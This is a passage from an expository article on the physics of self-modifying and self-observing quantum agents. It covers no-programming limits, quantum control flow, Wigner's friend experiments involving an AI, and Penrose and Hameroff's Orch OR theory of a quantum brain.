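A register of n qubits has only 2^n mutually orthogonal states. Ten qubits can therefore store 1,024 exact programs, the same number as ten bits. Storing every possible rotation of a single qubit would require an infinitely large register.

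A superposition of P and Q isn't a new program either. *Space Complexity of Streaming Algorithms on Universal Quantum Computers* (2020) points out that running it produces a joint superposition, in which each operation on the data is paired with its own state of the program register. The program register then records which operation was applied, like the second qubit in the first section's example of decoherence. Measuring only the data gives the same results as if a coin toss had picked one of the two programs.

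### Programs that sometimes fail or are slightly wrong

Nielsen and Chuang showed that a circuit can get round their theorem if it is allowed to fail. The program starts as two entangled qubits, with amplitude 1/√2 on 00 and on 11, and the desired operation is then applied to the second. To run the program, the computer jointly measures the data qubit and the first qubit of the pair. This measurement has four equally likely results. One leaves the second qubit in the state that the operation would have produced from the data. The other three leave it in the state that the operation would have produced if the data had first undergone a bit flip, a sign change or both.

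The measurement shows whether the run succeeded, but it uses up the program either way. For m data qubits, the chance of success is 1/4^m, so an operation on ten qubits works about once in a million attempts. Some restricted families of operations succeed much more often. *Probabilistic implementation of universal quantum processors* cites a method by Vidal and Cirac that can reach any desired success rate with a finite register, for operations that differ only in one angle.

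The alternative is to accept a small error in every run. Vlasov pointed out in *Classical programmability is enough for quantum circuits universality in approximate sense* that a finite set of orthogonal programs is then enough, and that these programs can be ordinary bits.

Quantum programs still seemed to be more compact than classical ones. In *Optimal universal programming of unitary gates*, Yang, Renner and Chiribella (2020) compared the two for a gate that turns a qubit's phase by some angle. They measured a program's error by how much it could change the probability of any outcome. A ten-bit classical program that names the nearest of 1,024 evenly spaced angles has an error of up to about 0.15%. A ten-qubit quantum program has an error of about 0.0005%.

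Hashimoto, Yoshida and Murao (2026), in *Barycentric programming*, removed this advantage by adding randomness to the classical program. Suppose the available angles are whole degrees and the desired one is 30.4. The program stores 30 with probability 60% and 31 with probability 40%. The errors in the two directions mostly cancel in the average, and the error that remains is proportional to the square of the spacing. With 1,024 angles, it is also only a few parts in a million. (The cancellation needs a new random choice for each run. A computer that stores one angle and reuses it repeats the same small error.)

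For a gate with ν adjustable parameters and a permitted error of ε, their randomized classical program takes about (ν/2) × log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant. An arbitrary one-qubit gate has three parameters, so an error of one in a million takes about 30 bits. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that quantum programs can't do noticeably better when the error is small. Without randomness, the classical program needs about 60 bits, which any computer can handle easily.

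### Branching in superposition

Programs also need to branch, and self-modifying programs branch a lot, since they do one thing if a change helps and another if it doesn't. A classical processor keeps the number of the current instruction in a program counter, and a jump changes that number. A quantum computer might keep its program counter in superposition and so follow several branches at once. *Quantum Control Machine* (Yuan, Villanyi and Carbin, 2023) showed why ordinary jumps don't work with such a counter.

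Their example is a six-line program that adds 1 to y if x is 0, and otherwise adds 1 to x. If the input is a superposition of x = 0 and x = 3, the program counter takes these values:

| | Branch with x = 0 | Branch with x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | line 1 | line 1 |
| After the test of x | line 2 | line 4 |
| After the addition | line 3 | line 5 |
| After the jump to the end | line 6 | line 6 |

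The last step is a problem because a quantum instruction has to be reversible, so it can never send two different states to the same one. Suppose the machine is at line 3 with amplitude 1/√2 and at line 5 with amplitude −1/√2, and x and y are the same in both branches. The jump would send both branches to the same state, where their amplitudes would cancel. The total probability would drop from 1 to 0, which is physically impossible.

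A classical program can usually be made reversible if it keeps a history, here a list of the lines visited. But the history would contain line 3 in one branch and line 5 in the other, so the branches could no longer interfere. The computer can erase the history by running the steps backwards, but only if it keeps a copy of the input, which also differs between the branches. Yuan and colleagues proved that no other way of storing extra information solves this problem.

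They also worked out that control flow can work if every control instruction is itself reversible and the program counter ends at the same value in every branch. In the example, x is still 0 at the end of the first branch but not at the end of the second, so the machine can use x to clear its record of which branch it took. A loop may run for a different number of rounds in each branch, but only up to a maximum fixed in advance, and the shorter branches have to wait for the longest.

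These rules limit how a quantum program could edit itself. Overwriting an instruction isn't reversible, because the result is the same whatever the old instruction was. The machine therefore has to keep the old instruction somewhere, and if that instruction differs between branches, the saved copy is another record that prevents interference. Yuan and colleagues also ruled out superpositions of programs in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take and return other functions. Its basic step simplifies an expression, which isn't reversible because different expressions can simplify to the same one.

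### When to stop

John Myers noticed a related problem in the 1990s. An early design for a universal quantum computer had a halt qubit that turned to 1 when the computation finished, and the user could check it from time to time. As *Remarks on Universal Quantum Computer* explains, if the branches of a superposition finish at different times, the halt qubit becomes entangled with the rest of the machine, and checking it spoils the computation.

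Masanao Ozawa replied in *Quantum Nondemolition Monitoring of Universal Quantum Computers* that the conflict was "only apparent". If the machine doesn't change its output after halting, checking the halt qubit doesn't change the probabilities of the final results. That is enough for a user who will measure the output anyway, but a subroutine whose output still has to interfere must finish at the same time in every branch.

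*The halting problem for universal quantum computers* makes a more basic objection, that a reversible machine can't reach a final state and then stay there. If a finished state leads to itself, no unfinished state can also lead to it, because two states of a reversible machine can't have the same successor. In practice, the operator runs the circuit for a fixed number of steps and then stops applying gates. A system that tests rewritten versions of itself in superposition would need such a time limit for all of them. It can't always find out in advance whether they would halt at different times. According to *Quantum Iterative Deepening with an application to the Halting problem* (2015), Miyadera proved that no algorithm can decide this for the branches of every quantum Turing machine.

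### A quantum computer that edits its own code

None of these problems arises if the qubits hold only data and the program consists of ordinary bits. *Quantum Random Access Stored-Program Machines* (Wang and Ying, 2020) defines such a machine, whose program is a list of integers in classical memory. The pair 9, 3 applies a Hadamard gate to qubit 3, and the pair 10, 3 applies a T gate to it. Other codes add numbers, jump to another instruction, or measure a qubit and store the result as a classical number.

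The program can overwrite its own integers while it runs. If it changes the 9 to a 10, the next pass applies a T gate instead of a Hadamard gate. It can also make the change depend on a measurement result. Some tasks require the program to edit itself, because each instruction names a fixed qubit, and the program reaches other qubits by changing the qubit number in the instruction.

This self-modifying quantum computer is no more powerful than one with a fixed program. Wang and Ying proved that a fixed-program quantum machine with more flexible addressing can simulate it with only a constant-factor slowdown. The problems that the fixed-program machine can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error are exactly those in BQP. Rewriting code is useful if it leads to a better algorithm, but it doesn't provide a speedup by itself.

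### Perrier and Bennett's argument

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, argue that quantum mechanics restricts self-modification much more severely. They focus on quantum-native agents, whose memory and processing are both quantum, rather than classical agents that run on quantum hardware. If such an agent's program or model of the world is an unknown quantum state, the agent can't read the state out, edit it and write it back. It also can't make a backup, or copy the program to call it from within itself, as an ordinary recursive program does. It can change its state only through gates, measurements and interactions, or through adjustable settings outside the quantum state.

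This follows from the no-cloning theorem if the agent's code is an unknown quantum state, but the code can instead be a classical description of a circuit, which lists the gates and the qubits they act on. With 1,000 logical qubits and up to four kinds of gate, each entry takes at most 22 bits, so a description of a million gates takes up less than three megabytes. The agent can copy, edit and restore this file any number of times. To test an edited version, it prepares fresh qubits and runs the new circuit repeatedly. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate a success rate to within about one percentage point.

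Perrier and Bennett allow for this in their other category and in their remark about adjustable settings. The no-programming theorem strengthens the reply. If a fixed processor can run a set of programs exactly and without fail, the programs must be mutually orthogonal. A measurement designed for that set can identify any of them without disturbing it, and a suitable gate can copy it. So a quantum program that works perfectly is as readable as a classical one, provided the system knows which set it belongs to.

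An agent might also learn an operation by experience, without a description of it. In Yang and colleagues' method, the agent applies an unknown gate to a prepared quantum state and stores the result for later use. The stored state could be a program that the agent can't copy. But Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the agent can measure straight away and store ordinary bits instead. When the error is small, this takes about as much memory as storing the quantum state, and the number of uses of the unknown gate grows no faster as the error shrinks.

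The argument is stronger when the agent needs to keep a particular quantum state, such as one from a quantum sensor, rather than an operation. The sensor may never produce that state again, and measuring it early would lose the advantage that Huang and colleagues demonstrated with their quantum memory. Even knowing how a state arose may not be enough to recreate it. For example, rerunning the first steps of Shor's algorithm would almost never produce the same superposition.

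Such an agent still has some protection against mistakes. Error correction repairs small faults without reading the state. If the agent keeps a classical list of the gates it has applied, it can undo a bad change by applying the inverse gates in reverse order, as long as it hasn't measured anything in between. This restores the old state but loses the new one, so the agent can't keep both to compare them.

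### Quantum AIXI

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It gives every environment that a computer program could generate a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. As AIXI acts and observes, it shifts weight towards environments that predicted its observations well, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

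*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) extends this model to agents and environments with quantum memories. The agent can take classical actions or quantum ones, such as applying a gate to part of the environment. It still learns by measuring, but measuring also changes the system it observes. Another complication is contextuality. For quantum systems in general, no list of fixed answers can correctly predict every measurement if each answer must stay the same regardless of which other measurements are made with it. The agent therefore can't assume that everything it might measure already had a definite value.

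Perrier argues for a quantum version of AIXI partly because classical computers need exponential overhead to simulate quantum systems. This overhead matters for any practical approximation, but not for the original AIXI, which has no limit on running time. If its actions and observations are classical, the original already considers quantum environments, because a program can calculate the probabilities of their measurement results. A quantum AIXI can do things that the original can't, such as sending qubits into its environment, but neither gains its abilities by rewriting itself. AIXI follows one fixed rule throughout, and its intelligence comes from the impossible amount of computation that rule requires.

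### Wigner on self-reproduction

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner used quantum mechanics to argue that self-reproduction is extremely unlikely. A system that modifies itself by building an improved copy would seem to face the same obstacle. Wigner supposed that an organism in quantum state v meets food in state w, and that the laws of physics turn the two into two organisms in state v plus leftovers in state r. *Replication and Evolution of Quantum Species* explains that if the organism has N basic states and the leftovers have R, the process has to satisfy N²R equations, but v, w and r supply only N + NR + R unknowns. When N and R are both 10, that is 1,000 equations for 120 unknowns. The mismatch is far larger for real organisms, which have vastly more states.

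Wigner treated the interaction between organism and food as random, and concluded that "it would be a miracle" if the equations had a solution. *Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) notes that Wigner found the argument "not truly conclusive". Christopher Fuchs writes in *Notes on a Paulian Idea* that Wigner came very close to discovering the no-cloning theorem, two decades before William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published it. Wigner observed that many different states must count as the living organism, and a single interaction can't copy all of them unless they are orthogonal or identical.

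The same observation weakens the conclusion about life. A bacterium doesn't reproduce its exact quantum state when it divides. The daughter cells have their molecules in different places, and they count as bacteria because they work the same way. Alicki, in *Physical limits on self-replication processes*, argues that Wigner's equation is therefore the wrong model. A looser condition called broadcasting fits better, because it requires only that each of the two resulting systems, taken separately, has the right statistics. Wigner's argument also assumes a random interaction, but the interactions in a cell follow the laws of chemistry.

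Constructor theory describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. Chiara Marletto used it in *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) to argue, against Wigner and David Bohm, that accurate self-reproduction is possible under "no-design laws", meaning laws that don't already contain the design of living things. On this account, an organism can reproduce accurately if it contains a replicator, a recipe made of separate units that the organism can copy one at a time and check for errors. The organism copies the recipe and then follows it to build everything else. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) adds that under such laws a highly accurate replicator is necessary as well as sufficient for accurate reproduction of complex organisms.

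DNA is a recipe of this kind. Its four bases are chemically distinct, so a cell can copy them much as a controlled-NOT gate copies a definite 0 or 1. Before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann had designed a self-reproducing machine that works on the same principle. The machine follows a description of itself to build a new machine, then copies that description into the new one. A quantum computer with a classical description of its circuits and hardware could reproduce this way too. The offspring would get the same program, but not the unknown quantum states in its parent's memory.

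### Searching a million possible changes

Quantum mechanics could help a self-modifying system find good changes. Suppose the system finds 20 places in its code where it could choose between two options, which gives 2^20 (about a million) possible versions. Only one passes a demanding test, and nothing indicates which. This is the same problem as opening the lock with 20 switches, so Grover's algorithm needs 804 checks, while a classical search needs about 524,000 on average.

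For each quantum check, a circuit builds the version that the 20 qubits describe, runs it on the test for a fixed number of steps, flips the sign of the amplitude if the version passes, and then undoes all its other work. The final measurement gives 20 ordinary bits, which almost certainly describe a version that passes. The system confirms this with one more test, backs up its old code and makes the change as any other program would, so it never has to keep its code in a quantum state.

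The quantum checks may take much longer, though. Each has to run for the full time limit, even for a version that fails at the first step, and then undo its intermediate computations. If a quantum check takes a million times as long as a classical one, as in the earlier crossover-time illustration, the classical search finishes about 1,500 times sooner. The quantum search would be faster only with 42 or more places to change.

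The advantage also doesn't grow from one improvement to the next. Ten successive searches of this size take about 8,000 quantum checks or 5.2 million classical ones, so the ratio is still about 650, and it shrinks if the system gets better at guessing which changes will work.

A Gödel machine could use quantum search to look for proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, and a quantum search could cover programs about twice as long with the same number of tests. Gödel's limit would still apply, because the search couldn't find a proof that doesn't exist.

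Larger gains are possible when the system's problem has the right structure. For example, the system might use a quantum computer to simulate strongly entangled materials and design better hardware for itself. The exponential speedup would apply to the physics problem, and the resulting design would again be stored as ordinary bits.

### Keeping the best version

If a system held all of its modified versions in superposition and ran them together, a measurement after one run would return a version at random, as with the settings of the lock. That version would almost certainly not be the best one, which some people imagine the system could find and keep.

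The system can't simply delete the other versions. Turning every version into the best one would send many different states to the same state, which isn't reversible. The system could move the unwanted information into other qubits, but it would first have to know which version is best, and that is the problem it is trying to solve. If it can only test versions, the theorem by Bennett and colleagues shows that the number of tests must be at least about the square root of the number of versions. Getting to the best version in a single step would take something like the nonlinear gates or postselection described in the previous section.

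A million ordinary computers could each test one version of the program, then find the best in 20 rounds of pairwise comparisons. Versions in a superposition can't be compared this way, because gates act on each one independently of the others, so one version's score can't affect another version. Interference can combine their amplitudes, but only after the circuit has erased every other difference between them, including the traces of their tests.

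The tests would also have to be simulated inside the quantum computer, as with the quantum reinforcement-learning agent. A test in the outside world, such as a robot trying a new way of walking, leaves traces that the computer can't erase.

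## What an agent in superposition can know about itself

A quantum computer can run any classical program, including one that reasons. If such a program reads a qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, it ends up in a superposition of having read 0 and having read 1. If no trace of the result leaks out, someone outside can still make the two versions of the program interfere. The agent can't copy its unknown quantum state to inspect it, as the previous section explained, but it can measure parts of itself.

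### Albert's automaton

In 1983, the philosopher David Albert argued that a quantum automaton can predict some combinations of facts only about itself. Yurov, in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, reproduces the construction. A small version needs one qubit and two memory cells, A and B:

1. The qubit starts in an equal superposition and cell A starts at 0.
2. The automaton measures the qubit with a controlled-NOT gate, which writes the qubit's value into cell A. The qubit and the cell now have amplitude 1/√2 on 00 and 1/√2 on 11.
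3. The automaton measures the qubit and cell A together, to check whether they are in exactly this entangled state. The answer is certain to be yes, so the measurement doesn't disturb them. The automaton writes "yes" in cell B.

The automaton now holds two correct predictions. Cell A is certain to match the qubit, and cell B records that repeating the joint measurement would give "yes" again. An outside observer can't have both, because finding out the qubit's value leaves the pair in 00 or 11, and the joint measurement then gives "yes" only half the time. If the automaton told anyone the value, the message would be an outside record and have the same effect.

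Albert's argument assumes that quantum mechanics applies to the automaton itself, with no collapse when it makes a measurement. It also counts a memory cell as a prediction if the cell is sure to match the result, even though cell A is neither definitely 0 nor definitely 1. Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that an automaton can predict and measure two incompatible quantities, but denies that it can know both values at once.

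The amplitudes partly support this doubt. If the pair had been in 00 alone, the joint measurement would have left it equally likely to be in 00 or 11. In the superposition, half of the final amplitude for "cell A contains 0" therefore comes from the part of the state in which the cell contained 1 before step 3. The cell matches the qubit now, but it is not guaranteed to hold the same value as before that step. Lab Manager's *An observer (Wigner's friend) performs a quantum measurement on a spin system* describes work by Časlav Brukner's team on a related limit on how well such an observer can predict its own future observations.

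### Breuer's limit

Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change.

A classical example shows why. Suppose a robot has a 10-bit memory and shares a room with a lamp that is either on or off. Together, the memory and the lamp have 2,048 possible states, but the memory alone has only 1,024. The robot can use one bit to track the lamp, but that bit is wrong in some of the 2,048 states, and nothing in the memory distinguishes those states from the ones in which it is right.

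Breuer's theorem is consistent with Albert's result. The theorem says that an observer can't tell apart all the states of a system that contains it, and it doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Albert's automaton only makes two correct predictions about a single state prepared in advance. It also doesn't measure all of itself, because cell B isn't part of the pair that it describes. Another cell could record the state of cell B, but then nothing would record the state of that other cell.

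Breuer (1996) concluded in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* that a measuring device can't determine whether it and the object it has measured are in a superposition or have lost their interference. In the example, cell A contains 0 or 1 equally often in both cases. A device outside the pair can distinguish the two cases by preparing the pair repeatedly and making the joint measurement each time. If the interference were gone, the chance of 20 "yes" answers in a row would be about one in a million.

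### Deutsch's test

In 1961, Wigner imagined a friend who measures a quantum system inside a sealed laboratory. The friend sees a definite result, but Wigner, outside, would describe the friend and the system as a superposition. Wigner thought the superposition must end before it reaches an observer. Testing this on a person is hopeless because it would require isolating and reversing everything that happened in the person's body.

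David Deutsch suggested in 1985 that an artificial intelligence could take the friend's place. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, describe and criticise the proposal. With a single qubit, it could go like this:

1. A Hadamard gate puts the qubit into an equal superposition.
2. The AI reads the qubit and thinks about the result.
3. It writes a note that it has seen one definite value, without revealing which.
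4. The operators run its computation backwards, which erases the value from its memory but leaves the note.
5. A second Hadamard gate acts on the qubit, and the operators measure it.

If quantum mechanics applies to the AI, the qubit always ends in 0, as in the circuit in the first section. If the AI's observation collapsed the state, the qubit would end in 0 only half the time.

Deutsch thought that a result of 0 every time would establish Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation. The interference needs both values, but the AI remembers seeing only one. Deutsch concluded that there must have been more than one copy of the AI, and that the copies later merged.

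The note is weak evidence for this. It has to be identical in both versions of the AI, because any difference would record the value and spoil the interference. Wiseman and colleagues point out that even an extra comma in one version would do this. The AI has to commit to the exact wording beforehand, so the note would appear whatever the AI experienced. A second huge quantum computer could check whether the AI was thinking of one of the two values, without finding out which. But trusting that check would mean assuming the quantum description that the experiment is supposed to test.

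The test could still refute theories in which an AI's observation causes collapse. But it couldn't single out many-worlds, because some other interpretations predict the same interference. Bub (2019) even argues in *‘Two Dogmas’ Redux* that the Everett interpretation is inconsistent in a scenario where one quantum automaton measures another's memory.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Wiseman and colleagues propose an experiment that doesn't need a note. They show that it would bring six assumptions into conflict:

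- **Local Agency:** a random choice in an experiment is uncorrelated with any relevant event that a signal from it, travelling no faster than light, couldn't reach.
- **Physicalism:** every thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time.
- **Ego Absolutism:** "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", rather than real only relative to some world or observer.
- **Friendliness:** if an independent party shows in open-ended conversation that its cognitive ability at least matches mine, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.
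- **Human-level AI:** a digital computer can run one in practice.
- **Universal quantum computing:** it can work at very large scale and very fast.

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) states that nobody can consistently hold all six. The six do not include the claim that quantum mechanics is universally true.

In the experiment, a human-level AI called QUALL-E runs on a quantum computer next to a person called Alice. Another person, Bob, is about a light-second away. QUALL-E and Bob each receive one qubit of an entangled pair. QUALL-E reads its qubit as 0 or 1, thinks about the value and sends Alice a message about it. Alice then chooses at random whether to read or rewind. If she reads, she takes QUALL-E's value as her own result. If she rewinds, she returns the message unread, runs QUALL-E's computation backwards and measures the qubit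 herself in a different way. Bob chooses at random between two measurements, 1 and 2.

They succeed if their results agree, unless Alice rewinds and Bob chooses measurement 2, in which case they succeed if their results differ. If the first four assumptions are true, their average success rate over the four combinations of choices is at most 75%.

The proof starts from QUALL-E's thought about its qubit. By Friendliness and Ego Absolutism, that thought is a fact in every run, including the runs that Alice later rewinds. If Bob's two possible results and Alice's result from rewinding were also facts, at most three of the four conditions could hold. This is because if QUALL-E's value matched both of Bob's, those two would be equal, so Alice's result couldn't agree with one and differ from the other. Nobody makes all the measurements in one run, so these other results don't all have to exist.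 But once QUALL-E's value is fixed, Local Agency makes the probabilities satisfy the same bound as if all the results existed.

Quantum mechanics predicts a success rate of up to about 85%. Experiments based on John Bell's 1964 theorem have already exceeded the same 75% limit, but deriving the limit for those experiments requires stronger assumptions, such as that the results are determined in advance. Exceeding it with QUALL-E would therefore rule out more theories.

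The experiment doesn't need a perfect reversal. If a fifth of the runs gave random results, the success rate would still be about 78%. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019), in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, proved an earlier version of the theorem and violated its limits in an experiment with photons. The friend was the photon's path, which "observed" the photon's polarisation, so few people would accept it as a real observer. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports the first violations with larger friends on quantum computers, although these friends are still nowhere near thinking systems.

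Kent (2023) argues in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* that the theorem needs a further assumption, because the number of thinking agents might change during the experiment. If the superposition contained one agent thinking 0 and another thinking 1, there would be no single fact about what was thought, which the proof needs. Kent also argues that the case for treating QUALL-E's thoughts as real depends on consciousness, not just human-level ability. Wiseman and colleagues avoid requiring consciousness because doing so would make Friendliness less plausible or less well defined for some readers.

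Wiseman and colleagues' experiment also needs QUALL-E's consent. An AI with human-level ability might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that rewinding would destroy the QUALL-E who made the observation and create a new one. They suggest that QUALL-E may need the option to stop any run.

### What the experiment would take

Wiseman and colleagues base their estimate on an AI that needs 10^15 bits of memory and 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and that takes one second to observe the qubit, think about it and compose a message.

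| Quantity for one second of thought | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Elementary logical operations | 10^19 |
| Logical qubits | 3 × 10^19 |
| Steps in sequence, with 10^8 operations at a time | 10^11 |
| Steps after moving data around and building the gates | 10^14 |
| Time per step | 189 microseconds |
| Total time | almost 600 years |

The machine would need so many qubits because making the computation reversible takes an extra qubit for each logical operation. At about 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, it would need around 3 × 10^22 physical qubits, more than 10^16 times as many as IonQ aims to have in 2030.

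QUALL-E's slow speed also means that Bob must be far away. No signal may pass between his measurement and QUALL-E's thinking while they take place, so if one thought takes 600 years, Bob has to be hundreds of light-years away.

Wiseman and colleagues think that better hardware and error correction could plausibly make the computation 10,000 to a million times faster, and that exploiting the AI program's structure could add another factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the top of both ranges, QUALL-E would run at roughly human speed. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA study, says that both the AI and the quantum computer appear technically feasible within the coming decades. That seems very optimistic for the quantum computer.

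### How interpretations read the result

Wiseman and colleagues match each assumption with at least one approach to quantum mechanics that rejects it:

| Approach | Assumption it rejects |
|---|---|
| Hidden variables, such as Bohmian mechanics | Local Agency |
| Many-worlds with a single non-physical mind | Physicalism |
| Everett's many-worlds, QBism, relational quantum mechanics | Ego Absolutism |
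| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness |
| Penrose's theory of mind and gravity | Human-level AI |
| Consciousness causes collapse | Universal quantum computing |

In Bohmian mechanics, hidden variables determine every result, but distant choices can influence them. In Everett's interpretation, QUALL-E's thought is real only relative to one branch of the quantum state. In QBism, an agent's thoughts are real for that agent but not necessarily for anyone else. In relational quantum mechanics, the physical process behind a thought is defined only relative to other systems.

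Spontaneous collapse theories add rare random events that keep large objects, such as human brains, in definite states. In a quantum computer, error correction would repair the errors these events cause, as it would any others. QUALL-E could then stay in a superposition in which nothing makes one of its thoughts the real one, so its thoughts wouldn't be real in the way a person's are.

A success rate above 75% wouldn't decide between these approaches. It would count against David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen's theory that consciousness causes collapse, because under that theory, QUALL-E couldn't enter the superposition. On Penrose's view, no program could qualify as QUALL-E. The result would also rule out the position that quantum theory needs no interpretation, since people who hold it don't question any of the six assumptions.

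### Why this doesn't make an agent better at solving problems

Albert's automaton runs on ordinary quantum gates, so a classical computer can calculate the probability of any answer it gives. Its unusual pair of predictions is also no use to anyone else, because reporting the qubit's value makes the other prediction unreliable.

Yurov nevertheless suggests that the automaton can "understand" both a formal system and a true statement the system can't prove, which would explain an ability Penrose attributes to human mathematicians. Yurov represents the system and the statement by two incompatible measurements and calls the argument far from rigorous. Correctly predicting both measurements doesn't amount to knowing that the statement is true, and Yurov accepts that the automaton doesn't prove it.

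QUALL-E would have no advantage in reasoning either, because it runs a classical program. A classical computer running the same program would reach the same conclusions, and by the estimate above it would do so about 20 billion times faster. Wiseman and colleagues mention giving QUALL-E quantum subroutines with quadratic speedups, but only to recover some of the time lost by running it on a quantum computer.

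## Whether brains use quantum effects to think

QUALL-E would be a classical program running on quantum hardware. Some scientists suspect that the human brain is the opposite case, a quantum computer that looks like ordinary wet tissue. People who say that the brain is "quantum" can mean three different things:

- **Quantum mechanics underlies the brain's chemistry.** Nobody disputes this, but it is just as true of a laptop.
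- **The brain relies on a specific quantum effect.** For example, a particle can tunnel through an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics, and this speeds up some reactions in cells.
- **The brain performs quantum computation.** Many of its parts would have to share a superposition, and interference between the branches would have to affect what a person thinks.

Quantum effects in the brain would have little bearing on what hardware intelligence needs unless the brain used them for quantum computation. If tunnelling speeds up a reaction, a classical model of a neuron can use the faster rate. But if thinking depended on interference among thousands of entangled parts, a classical model might be exponentially slower.

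### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known case for a quantum brain began with logic rather than biology. Roger Penrose argued in two books, published in 1989 and 1994, that no program can capture mathematical understanding. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a program F proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician could recognise as true.
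2. Gödel's method produces a statement G about F that is true if F never proves G, and false if it does.
3. If F proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it never proves G, and G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and therefore recognises that G is true. But F doesn't prove G, which contradicts the first step.

The standard reply is that step 4 is too strong. The mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F, which is supposed to match human reasoning, is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. But F can prove that G is true if F is consistent, so the mathematician has no advantage over F here.

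People have no guarantee that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in axioms that Gottlob Frege had taken to be basic laws of logic. If the brain follows a program, nobody has a copy of it, so nobody could write down the program's statement G.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that his argument is about what they could establish in principle. But this replaces real mathematicians with an ideal one who never ends up with a false belief. Real brains could still run a program that makes mistakes, corrects some of them, and operates on the unproven assumption that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove, but a program can still make good guesses.

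If Penrose's argument worked, it would also rule out ordinary quantum computers as models of the mind, because a classical program can simulate them. He therefore needs new physics, and looks for it in the collapse of superpositions.

### Collapse through gravity

Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, in the 1990s. "Reduction" means the collapse of a superposition into a single outcome. In standard quantum mechanics, collapse is a rule for calculating the results of measurements, but Penrose thinks it is a physical event that gravity causes, whether or not anyone is measuring.

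According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places would therefore produce a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. Penrose proposes that this is unstable and collapses after an average time of

τ ≈ ħ/E_G,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For an object superposed in two positions, E_G is the energy it would take to pull two copies of it apart against their mutual gravity. Lajos Diósi had suggested a similar formula earlier, so physicists call this the Diósi–Penrose model.

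Gravity is so weak that superpositions of small objects hardly ever collapse. For a carbon nucleus displaced by about its own size, E_G is roughly 10^−47 joules, which gives a collapse time of about 300,000 years. Collapse within 25 milliseconds needs an E_G of about 4 × 10^−33 joules, which would take hundreds of trillions of such nuclei in a joint superposition. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, estimate that a superposition of a live and a dead cat would collapse in far less than 10^−43 seconds.

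### Why microtubules

Penrose had no part of the brain in mind for this process until Hameroff suggested microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, usually arranged in 13 columns. Hameroff had already proposed that tubulins could store and process information by switching between two states. Each neuron contains about a billion tubulins, and because neurons don't divide, their microtubules can stay assembled for a long time.

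Orch OR describes a moment of consciousness as follows:

1. Signals arriving from other neurons set the states of the tubulins.
2. Many tubulins enter a joint superposition, isolated from their surroundings, and carry out a quantum computation. Entanglement may spread to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, which are small channels between cells.
3. After a time of about ħ/E_G, the superposition collapses and each tubulin is left in a single state. The collapse is accompanied by a moment of experience.
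4. The resulting states affect whether the neuron fires.

Hameroff and Penrose originally matched this cycle to a brain rhythm of about 40 waves a second, which allows 25 milliseconds for each collapse. They calculated that this requires about 20 billion tubulins in superposition. If 0.1% of the tubulins in each neuron take part, 20,000 neurons would be needed, which is similar to some estimates of how many neurons are active together in a conscious perception.

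Keeping 20 billion proteins coherent for 25 milliseconds would be difficult in warm tissue, so the 2014 paper offers an alternative based on beats. Two musical notes of nearly the same pitch produce a slow pulsing at the difference between their frequencies. Similarly, two quantum oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would produce beats at 40 cycles a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that each collapse could take only 10^−8 seconds and leave behind a classical oscillation at the beat frequency.

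A faster collapse needs a larger E_G. By the same rule, shortening the time from 25 milliseconds to 10^−8 seconds takes 2.5 million times as many tubulins. If 0.1% of each neuron's tubulins took part, this would require 50 billion neurons, about half of those in the brain. Hameroff and Penrose give a figure of a billion neurons, which is enough only if about 5% of the tubulins take part. They also assume that the collapse takes much longer than one cycle of the fast oscillation, but at 10 megahertz a cycle lasts 10^−7 seconds, so the superposition would collapse after a tenth of a cycle. They describe their figures as extremely rough and the beat proposal as tentative.

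The formula for τ doesn't contain anything non-computable either. In its current form, the Diósi–Penrose model treats the moment of collapse as random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Orch OR adds the assumption that some unknown, non-computable law selects the outcome. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that entanglement with the surroundings would hide any such selection behind random noise. Even in a perfectly isolated system, evidence of non-computable selection would be hard to find, because every finite list of outcomes is the output of some program.

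### Tegmark's calculation

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how long superpositions could last in the brain. Interference can affect the result of a process if the superposition involved outlasts it, but the process behaves classically if the superposition decoheres much sooner.

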